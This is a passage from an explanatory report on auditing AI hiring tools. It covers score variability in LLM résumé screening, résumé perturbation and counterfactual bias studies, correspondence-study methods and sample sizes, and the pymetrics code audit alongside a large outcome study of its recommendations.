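The result doesn't show how often the software misjudges real applicants, few of whom answer in the wrong language. Suppose half the applicants with poor English score 6 or more. The employer then wrongly passes 10 people if 20 of 1,000 applicants have poor English, and 150 if 300 do. The test also doesn't measure the opposite error, a low score for someone who speaks English well, which would matter more to applicants.

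Measuring an error rate requires a sample of real applicants and a separate measure of their English. To estimate a rate of around 10% to within five percentage points, an auditor would need about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05², or 138 people. That is much more work than making three phone calls, and the vendor or employer controls access to the applicants.

Striking failures are still useful because they take few resources to find, are easy to understand, and show later auditors where to look. But reports of them can be too vague to use. Sami Makelainen describes connecting a leading video interview platform to a computer-generated person, which received scores similar to those of human candidates. The account omits the platform's name and the scores, so nobody can repeat the test and the vendor has no specific claim to respond to.

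### Identical résumés in two products

Many newer products score applicants with a large language model, which produces a written rating from the résumé and job description. These models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different scores. An auditor therefore has to start by submitting the same résumé and job description more than once and comparing the scores.

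The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, using free trials in January and February 2026. Talenteria uses OpenAI's models for at least some of its screening. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* describes how the group created ten identical job listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent one of ten identical applicants to each listing.

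| Résumé and role | Talenteria (out of 10) | Manatal |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 | Not reported as a range |
| Human-written, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 | 28% for eight of the ten |
| ChatGPT-written, technologist | 4.4 to 4.57 | 55% and 78% among the scores |

The variation was large enough for the same résumé to pass or fail by chance. When the group set a pass mark of 6 on Talenteria, two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below it. Ten applications give only a rough estimate, and the true chance of failing could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

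Talenteria's video interview scores also varied, ranging from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal officer across 16 sessions with scripted answers. This evidence is weaker than the résumé test because the automated interviewer sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one, so the interviews were not quite identical.

Both products preferred ChatGPT's résumés. Privacy International emphasizes that the best ChatGPT résumé on Talenteria beat the worst human one by 3.67 points, but comparing extremes exaggerates the difference. The technologist scores are more convincing, because the lowest ChatGPT score was 1.1 points above the highest human one. The two résumés did not contain the same facts, so this was not a clean perturbation study. But the ChatGPT version left out the names of employers and universities and had a placeholder in square brackets instead of the degree, omissions that should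 have counted against it. The group suspects that the products matched keywords, since ChatGPT had written the résumé using the language of the job description.

The test did not include a clearly stronger or weaker human applicant for the same job, so the 1.73-point spread among legal officers is harder to judge. If good and bad candidates typically score five points apart, a spread of that size would affect only close calls, but if they score one point apart, it would be larger than the difference between them.

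Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them. It also said it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, changed its scoring logic and let recruiters override the match score, so some of the results might no longer hold.

### Rewriting a résumé without changing its facts

Privacy International could not say exactly what score each candidate deserved. Chen and Xiao (2026) solved this problem in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* by inventing candidates with known levels of qualification. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they require, and created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each.

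Each of the 102 candidates had an original résumé and four rewrites. One rewrite added redundant summaries, one turned bullet points into paragraphs, one polished the prose as an AI writing tool might, and one imitated the errors software makes when it extracts text from a badly laid-out file. An automatic check removed any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill, leaving 505 of the 510 versions.

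Six small open models then scored each résumé separately against the requirements of the job. Chen and Xiao define "validity" as the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. This measures agreement with their own design, not with job performance. Their flip rate is the share of pairwise comparisons whose result changed after a rewrite. The table shows some of the results, with a constant score added for comparison.

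| Scorer | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0% | 0% |
| BM25, a keyword-matching formula | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |

The keyword formula was by far the most stable of the real scorers, but it put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time. Its stability came partly from the test itself, because the rewrites kept most of the phrases the formula searches for. Llama-3.1-8B was much better at identifying the stronger candidate, but its result changed in three comparisons out of ten. An auditor who ran only an invariance test would have recommended the keyword formula.

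The flip rates include comparisons in which neither order is wrong, because a fifth of the 255 pairs consisted of candidates from the same tier. Even if all of those comparisons had flipped, about 12% of the comparisons between unequal candidates must also have flipped for Llama-3.1-8B to reach 29.6%. A move from a tie to a narrow lead also counts as a flip, which raises the rate for models that give round numbers. The paper reports no flip rate for unchanged résumés scored twice, so some of the flips could be random variation like that found by Privacy International.

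### Changing who the applicant seems to be

Auditors can use the same method to test for discrimination by changing a detail that suggests the applicant's sex or age and leaving the qualifications alone. Wilson and Caliskan did an early study of this kind on language models in 2024. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as confirming that these models reproduce many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring algorithms.

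Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 fictional candidates for five jobs. They then generated nine variants that hinted at sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A separate model ranked the candidates by how closely the meaning of each résumé matched the job description. The researchers calculated nine measures for the neutral version and for each variant.

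Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the team's tolerances for every variant. A few results for ranking quality and for how far candidates moved in the ranking were borderline. One of these was for the neutral version, which contained no demographic hint, so a borderline result on this test is not necessarily a sign of bias. The findings are mildly reassuring about this one ranking method, but they come from a company with a stake in the result, and the team tested a pipeline it calls representative rather than a named product.

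*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to find individual decisions that depended on protected characteristics. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics with those of the favored group, scores the person again and flags the decision if it changes. Despite its title, the paper contains no evidence about hiring software, because Barach tested the method on census records used to predict income and criminal records used to predict reoffending.

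The method's accuracy score of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is also less impressive than it looks. Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when the characteristics change, and the method finds biased decisions by measuring the size of that same change, so it was almost bound to score well.

### From a model to a product

Bayerischer Rundfunk, Schellmann and Wall, and Privacy International tested products that employers could use, while Chen and Xiao, Yashwant and colleagues, and Barach did not. The difference matters because a vendor adds a lot to a model before an employer sees a score.

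Changing only the prompt can greatly change a model's results. When Chen and Xiao put their request in the chat format Gemma-2-2B was trained on, the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, but its flip rate also rose, from 36.3% to 45.6%. A vendor that spent months on its prompt might do much better than an academic's first attempt, or might improve one figure while worsening the other.

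Scores can also depend on the software that extracts text from a file. In Chen and Xiao's breakdown for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated layout damage flipped 47.2% of comparisons, more than any other rewrite. A product that extracts text well might avoid most of those flips. A vendor could also score each résumé nine times and report the average, which would cut purely random error to a third but would not remove a consistent preference for ChatGPT's prose.

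Filters and thresholds applied after the model can introduce faults that no test of the model would find. With the pass mark on Talenteria set at 6, every technologist should have gone into the reject folder, but only two did. Both had scored 2.83, and other applicants with the same score were not put in the folder. Talenteria also offered "knockout" questions that disqualify applicants. One asked which programming languages they knew, with Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. An applicant who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL received one star out of four and the verdict "No match".

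The employer's settings also change the scores. When Privacy International added a requirement on Manatal for proficiency in any one of six languages, including English, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%. The group considered the rise unexplained because the résumé listed no language qualifications. However, a résumé written in English might reasonably have met the requirement.

A test of a general model is therefore weak evidence for or against any particular product, and is more useful for suggesting what to test next. An auditor could use Chen and Xiao's rewrites just as well on a purchased account, and would then see the combined effect of the prompt, the file reader and the model. The small models in their study are also far less capable than the GPT-5 that Talenteria now uses, so the flip rates may not carry over.

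Testing a product through a trial account also differs from using it as a paying customer. Talenteria said that its customers usually receive guidance on features such as knockout questions, which it intends for strict requirements like a work permit. Guidance might well prevent the programming question, but it would not make identical résumés receive identical scores.

The company also releases a new version about once a month, so any audit soon goes out of date. Two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may face different scoring. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) records how the group set up its accounts and listings. Repeating the test with the same résumés would show whether the newer model is more consistent.

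## What can invented applicants reveal?

Auditors can use a trial account to see how software scores a résumé, but not what happens to the person who sent it. They can find that out by applying for real jobs as invented applicants. Social scientists used this method to study employers long before employers used software to read applications, and sock-puppet audits apply it to live computer systems.

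### Making up an applicant

Auditors write résumés for invented people with comparable qualifications and randomly give each one a signal of a trait such as race. They submit the applications, record which ones get a reply, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference in reply rates too large to be luck must come from the trait or from something else the signal conveys.

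The best-known study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The two economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took real résumés from job sites, removed the names and contact details, and used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago ones in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones.

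Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to find first names that were distinctively white or Black, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, distinctively Black names that many people did not recognize as such. They answered most job advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, putting a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair.

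Applicants with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names received one for every 15. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé brought applicants with white-sounding names nearly 30% more callbacks but helped those with Black-sounding names less.

Earlier researchers sent trained actors to job interviews. No two actors are identical, and these actors knew the purpose of the study, so they might have behaved differently without meaning to. Written applications avoid both problems and cost much less.

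### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the idea to online platforms and described five designs.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and its behavior depends on the data it receives |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect their results | Memory is unreliable, and causes are hard to establish |
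| Scraping audit | Send many queries and save the results | No random assignment; platforms often forbid it |
| Sock-puppet audit | Use programs that pose as users with assigned traits | Deception, and false data in a live system |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as the testers | Cost |

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely because they expected sock puppets to cause legal trouble. They also noted that a traditional study estimates how common discrimination is among many employers or landlords, while an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which is likely to fight back.

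### 83,000 applications to 108 employers

The largest correspondence study so far comes close to doing both. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between late 2019 and 2021. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications to each job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name, and also varied sex, age and other traits at random.

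Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the contact rate for Black names, far below the 50% that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Much of this difference comes from the higher overall contact rate, since their gap was only about three points, with one callback per 10 résumés for white names and one per 15 for Black names.

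The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favored men and others favored women, but these differences canceled out on average, so an audit that pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination.

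### How many applications are enough?

Small gaps require large samples. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between contact rates of 25% and 23%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of applications needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is the value for the significance level, and 0.84 is the value for the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × 0.3646 / 0.0004, or about 7,150 applications per group and 14,300 in all. Detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many.

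Sending both names to the same job reduces the required sample. Employers contact nearly every applicant for some jobs and none for others, and this variation cancels out within a pair. In the study by Kline and colleagues, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, was 0.17 points for race, which they assigned in pairs, and 0.30 points for sex, which they did not. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, pairing cuts the sample by roughly two thirds, to about 2,300 per group in this example.

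An employer would still probably notice that many applications. Kline and colleagues planned at most 500 applications per group for any company, enough to reliably detect a gap of about four points, twice the average. By using the results from all 108 companies to judge how common discrimination was, they nevertheless identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants. They expected at most 5% of these, or about one company, to be false alarms. They could not clear the other 85, because they would usually have missed a gap of one or two points at a single company.

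### Whose decision is a callback?

When an application gets no reply, neither the applicant nor the auditor can tell whether the software rejected it, a recruiter did, or the employer had already filled the job. The table shows how two causes could produce the gap in the sample-size example.

| Applicants | Software passes | Recruiter contacts, of those passed | Contacted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
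| White names | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Black names, if the software is biased | 46% | 50% | 23% |
| Black names, if the recruiter is biased | 50% | 46% | 23% |

Equal contact rates don't rule out bias in the software either. If the software passed only 46% of Black applicants and the recruiter contacted 54% of those, the overall rate would again be about 25%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) identifies the inability to observe the role of algorithms as a basic limit of correspondence studies.

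Kline and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing hiring platforms. Eighty-three of the 108 companies took applications through an outside provider's system, and some of these providers advertise automated screening. If the providers' software caused the differences between companies, those using the same provider should have had similar racial gaps. They reported that providers explained 0.1% of the variation in these gaps, but this appears to be a decimal error. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points across providers and 1.85 across companies, which would make the share about 10%, or (0.6 / 1.85)².

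Even 10% is a small share, so the conclusion that the platforms were not an important cause of the differences between companies is reasonable. But this comparison would not detect a penalty that every provider's software imposed equally. Two employers can also use the same provider with different settings, or buy their scoring software from someone else. The applications also date from before language-model scoring became widespread.

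Auditors can isolate the vendor's role by posing as the employer as well as the applicant. Schellmann and Wall advertised a fake job on the products they tested, and Privacy International created its own listings, so both saw the scores directly. But their tests left out a real employer's settings, thresholds and recruiters.

### Discrimination without a name

A correspondence study also misses bias based on other parts of the résumé, because its matched applicants have comparable schools, addresses and job histories. If software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and women have more of them, it will disadvantage real women while treating the invented men and women alike. In legal terms, the method detects disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, but can easily miss disparate impact, where a neutral criterion like employment gaps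 disadvantages a protected group.

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) examined the search engines that recruiters use to find candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. The researchers searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. The audit relied mainly on scraped data about real people. The researchers inferred each candidate's gender from their first name, then compared the ranks of men and women with similar visible features, such as experience, education and how well their job titles matched the search.

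Men ranked slightly higher in all 12 statistical models in the study's supplementary materials, and the difference was significant in 11. The models predict the base-2 logarithm of rank, and the coefficients for being a man run from −0.012 to −0.071. Even with the largest coefficient, a man's rank is 2^−0.071, or 0.95, times that of a similar woman, so he would appear at about 48th place when she appears at 50th. That would rarely matter to a recruiter who reads the whole list, but it could matter if it moved someone onto or off the first page.

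In controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature. The gap therefore probably came from a difference between men's and women's résumés that the models did not capture, such as wording. Invented candidates whose résumés differed only in name would not have revealed the gap.

A later analysis of the same data, *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019), examined 412 lists of at least 100 candidates. It found that 6% appeared biased against women and 3% against men, regardless of the assumption used about how far down the list recruiters read. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) found minority groups under-represented near the top of the results for many searches. Neither result establishes a cause, because real candidates differ in ways an outsider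 can't fully measure.

### Applicants who are hard to invent

Kline and colleagues could audit only employers whose websites accepted their applications. They chose the 108 companies partly for this reason, and dropped some in later rounds when new technical barriers appeared. Employers that ask for a government ID or a live video call would be even harder to audit. The method therefore works best on simple application forms, and may miss the employers that automate the most.

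Some companies in the study required personality tests or other assessments. The team prepared the answers in advance and made sure that every invented applicant passed. This kept the applications moving, but it means the experiment provides almost no evidence about the tests themselves. The team found no significant difference in racial gaps between companies that used a battery of such tests and those that did not, which is unsurprising because no invented applicant could fail.

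Games and videos are harder to fake. Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play 12 or 16 games, and a person or a program imitating one has to play them for every invented applicant. Changing the name afterward would presumably achieve little, because the models score the play, not the name. Video brings back the old problem with actors, which the edited clips that Bayerischer Rundfunk used partly solve.

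Invented applicants are also harder to use with software that looks people up online, such as the version of Humantic AI that Rhea and colleagues tested. An invented applicant has no online history, and the software might attach a stranger's profile to the application.

Writing matched résumés by hand is slow, and a vendor may retrain its model before auditors finish. Language models write them faster, as they did for Yashwant and colleagues, but a model asked to change only the applicant's apparent age might also make the work history sound weaker. Scoring software that uses a similar model might also favor the writing model's style, so Yashwant and colleagues recommend writing and scoring with models from different families.

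### What else a name conveys

A name can suggest social class as well as race. If employers respond to class, the study still measures a real disadvantage for people with those names, but it would be wrong to attribute that disadvantage to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the average education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. They also found that an address in a wealthier neighborhood did not help Black applicants more than white ones, which it might have done if employers were guessing class from names.

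Kline and colleagues compared the individual names within each group and found no significant differences in contact rates, so a few odd names are unlikely to have driven the result. The comparison can't rule out an association that all the distinctively Black names share.

Using many names helps with the first problem. Kline and colleagues had about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large résumé study covering the whole US labor market, used only two for each group, such as Kiara Banks and Jasmin Booker for Black women. If employers disliked one of the two names for a reason other than race or sex, that dislike would distort the results for half of that group's applications.

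### Deceiving employers

These studies break two ordinary rules of research ethics, because the employers don't consent and the researchers lie to them. They also take up employers' time. At one minute each, reading the applications from Kline and colleagues would take recruiters about 1,400 hours, or 13 hours per company. Employers also contacted the invented applicants about 20,000 times, and some real applicants may have waited longer for a reply as a result.

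Repeated studies could do more lasting harm if recruiters learn to distrust résumés that look like researchers' inventions. Real applicants with similar résumés would suffer, and later studies would be less accurate. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) cite a count of 90 résumé studies of labor market discrimination between 2005 and 2016, many of them on the same job boards.

The usual defense of sending invented applicants comes from the Belmont Report, the foundation of US research ethics, which allows researchers to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Sandvig and colleagues argue that finding evidence of discrimination is important enough to justify some deception and wasted time, but that answering trivial questions is not. They contrast discrimination audits with a 2001 study of customer service, in which a Columbia University professor wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming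 that their food had poisoned him. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and two dozen restaurant owners sued.

Urman and colleagues (2024) add that there is often no other way to document discrimination reliably, and that courts have deemed classic audits legal. The first point is a strong argument for auditing employers, who won't admit in a survey to breaking the law. It is a weaker argument for auditing software that can be tested through a purchased account, without involving a recruiter.

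Kessler and colleagues developed an alternative that avoids deception. Employers rate résumés they know are hypothetical, and the researchers use the ratings to match each employer with real job seekers, so employers have a reason to answer honestly. The ratings provide more detail than a yes-or-no callback. But employers who know that researchers are watching may hide a prejudice, and the method bypasses any software that would normally screen applications first.

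Researchers can also limit the harm by not naming the employers. In the 2026 study of the US labor market, reviewers ruled that the experiment was not human subjects research, and the team agreed to keep the audited organizations anonymous. Anonymity does little to weaken a study that estimates how common discrimination is, but in an audit of a single vendor, it would keep employers and applicants from learning which product to avoid.

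## What does an audit with the vendor's cooperation prove?

Pymetrics's games are hard to audit with invented applicants, but the company has given outside researchers access to its system. In 2020 it showed its source code to a team of computer scientists, who concluded that the code enforced the four-fifths rule. It gave another team four years of real applicants' scores, and that team found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs it could test.

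Both studies were cooperative audits. An agreement with the vendor lets auditors see things they could never learn by submitting fake résumés, but it also affects which questions they ask. Readers therefore learn very little from being told only that a product "passed an audit".

### From games to a recommendation

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics builds a model. The employer picks high performers in the role, typically 50 to 100, who play 12 games. Pymetrics then fits a model that separates their play from that of other people in its database, and the model gives high scores to applicants who play like the high performers.

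Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race, with each group equally represented. The company calculates the impact ratio with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If either ratio falls below 0.8, a data scientist looks for a combination of features that raises it. The company says it doesn't release a model if no such combination is found.

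### Reading the code

A team at Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, did the audit in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics supplied internal manuals and eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that the company's data scientists start from. Six came from recent client projects. Pymetrics picked five of these at random and the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test. The eighth came with the full data behind one model, and the team spent most of its time on that notebook.

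The team asked five questions:

| Question | What the team did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the manuals describe? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | Read the code | No, only the test afterward does |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test? | Fed the software manipulated data on employees | Every attempt failed |
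| Could a pymetrics employee release a biased model? | Studied the review process | Yes, but a second data scientist would have to miss it or collude |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test? | Tried other ways of filling in missing values | No substantial change |

For the third question, the team considered how clients might manipulate their data, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times and presenting the results as those of 50 people. Manipulated data sometimes stopped the software from finding an acceptable model, but never produced a biased model that passed.

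The answer to the fourth question is less reassuring, because the software let a data scientist upload a model without running the test, and the system that received the model did not run it either. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues considered a reasonable safeguard. An automatic test at upload would have been stronger, since it wouldn't depend on anyone's attention.

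The last question arose because players sometimes skip games or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled in the missing data with the median value for all players. This method could have skewed the comparison, because the pattern of missing data for Black players differed from that of several other groups. When the missing data were filled in by other methods, the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. That result doesn't cover an employer who wants only the top tenth of applicants, and it comes from one model built for one client.

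Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their final report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the limits they had set out.

### What the auditors agreed to leave out

Wilson and colleagues accepted considerable limits before starting. They agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or its racial categories, or to test combinations of race and gender such as Black women. The reason was partly legal, since someone might sue pymetrics for choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognize.

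The team did not examine whether the games measure anything useful or predict job performance, so the audit would have come out the same if high scorers were no better at the job than anyone else. The team considered those questions beyond the expertise of computer scientists. Pymetrics showed the team a confidential presentation of validation studies, and the team urged the company to publish them.

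Two other gaps mattered more. The team did not check Pymetrics's claim that it retested models every year on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. It also could not directly check whether the bias group resembled real applicants. About 40% of the players in that group came from the United States and the rest from around the world, while a particular job might attract mostly recent graduates in one city.

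The auditors also assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith. They watched one of its data scientists build and release a model, and the process matched the notebooks. A dishonest company could have staged the demonstration, although nothing suggests that pymetrics did.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed data from after release, consisting of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each application they had the score, pymetrics' recommendation, and the applicant's race if the applicant had given it.

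Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' researchers had previously published a pooled analysis with the same outcome. But the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
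|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The team counted a position as having adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Without the correction, the number of positions flagged for Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. The 82 are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same procedure flagged only four positions for White applicants.

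In the flagged positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at a rate that was, on average, 29 percentage points lower than the rate for the most favored group. At equal rates, 11,513 more of Black applicants' 39,986 applications would have succeeded.

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, not of all 1,746. The researchers didn't test the rest, which may or may not have had adverse impact. The flagged positions drew an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions drew at most 170. This difference is partly because statistical significance is easier to reach with more applicants, and it helps to explain how a tenth of the positions could receive a quarter of the applications.

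About 60% of applicants had no race on record, in some cases because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the affected positions and people. That seems likely, but if the applicants who gave their race did better or worse than the others, the ratio for an individual job could be too high or too low.

The study also examined the combinations that the earlier contract had excluded. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women specifically.

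Two of the team's choices make it harder to draw legal conclusions from these results. The team applied a US standard to positions worldwide, but only 55% of the employers were in North America. It also counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its own publications, although some employers sort applicants into finer tiers.

### How a pass can hide a failure

Suppose that an employer uses one vendor to fill two kinds of job:

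| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 140 of 200 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.57 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

The pooled ratio of 0.92 passes easily, even though each job fails the rule for one group. A Black applicant for the finance job has little more than half the chance that a White applicant has, and is not helped by other Black applicants doing well in the warehouse. White applicants for the warehouse job have an impact ratio of 0.71.

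Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the pass rate is 80% for every group in the warehouse job and 40% for every group in the finance job. If 300 of 400 Black applicants and 100 of 400 White applicants apply for the finance job, and the rest apply for the warehouse job, the overall pass rates are 50% and 70%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.71, even though both groups have the same pass rate in each job.

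Pymetrics' combined data hid large gaps in some positions because hundreds of others had small gaps. This probably hid more than gaps in opposite directions cancelling out, since few positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Grouping positions by occupation didn't reveal much more. In business and financial jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, yet about 16 of the 115 positions had adverse impact on them.

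When each position is tested separately, one with few applicants may pass only because it yields too little data. The finance job's 30-point gap is highly significant with 200 applicants in each group. With 20 in each, the test statistic would be 1.91, just below the required 1.96, and the job would not count as having adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact by position. They note that the example calculation for New York City's audit law appears to merge positions and employers. This matters for vendors like pymetrics, which BABL AI audited under that law in *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that pymetrics' published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. She suspected that buyers also took such audits at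 face value.

### Why both studies can be right

Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics tested its models before releasing them, while Bommasani and colleagues measured the models' effects on the people who then applied. A model can pass the test and still fail in use because the people in the bias group differ from the people who apply. Suppose a model passes 70% of White players and 60% of Black players in the bias group, for a ratio of 0.86. If it passes 75% and 55% of actual applicants, the ratio falls to 0.73, and the job has adverse impact even though the code worked exactly as the manuals describe.

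Other differences between the studies may contribute. Wilson's team examined standard models in mid-2020, while the later data cover four years and may include customized models that the code audit did not cover. The studies also used different cut-offs.

It is harder to explain why the annual retests did not prevent the disparities. They may have caught some of the failing models, but only after thousands of people had applied. Or the retests may have pooled applicants from too many positions. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so each model served about three on average, and a test of all of a model's applicants together could miss a failure in one position. The two studies don't show whether either explanation is right, because Wilson's team did not examine the retests and Bommasani's team did not see how pymetrics developed its models.

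The researchers with the code had little evidence about real applicants, and those with the outcomes could not explain why a model favored one group. An auditor with both the code and the outcomes could have traced a failing position back to the features responsible.

### Rejected everywhere

Pymetrics' software may score the same person more than once if they apply to several large employers. The company stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can hurt a person's applications to more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when someone applies to several positions and pymetrics recommends them for none. This happened to 10% of the people who applied to exactly four positions and 4% of those who applied to exactly ten.

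These rates are higher than chance would produce. On average, Pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If each application were rejected independently at that rate, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), and about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications.

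Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The 10% is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to exactly four positions.

In a few cases the cause was a shared model. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model could receive the same score twice. More often, different models probably weighted the same stored results in similar ways.

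Systemic rejection can be justified. If a typing test is accurate, slow typists will fail it wherever they apply. A lottery would match the independent baseline perfectly, even though it ignores ability. The harm depends on whether the rejected people could have done the jobs, and the researchers had no measure of applicants' quality or of job performance after hiring. HR Dive reports that Bana suggested a partial remedy, in which employers would let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they fare.

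The observed rates may also be inflated because people whom pymetrics rejects have more reason to keep applying, so the group with ten applications is likely to include unusually many people who score badly. The researchers avoided this problem in a simulation by having pymetrics run 939 randomly selected applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. The researchers then limited each person to models linked, through shared applicants, to those the person had actually faced. Under that limit, people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

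Bommasani and colleagues also examined the callbacks that Kline and colleagues recorded for invented applicants. They found no excess of systemic rejection, and suggest that such an excess may be distinctive to a market where one vendor screens everyone. This comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, who therefore had little reason to agree on whom to reject, with or without a shared vendor.

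Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires. The researchers could not determine whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, or how recruiters used the recommendations.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, appears not to have responded publicly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver did not answer Fortune's request for comment, and the Financial Times reports in *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring* that it also received no response.

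### HireVue's audit without code or data

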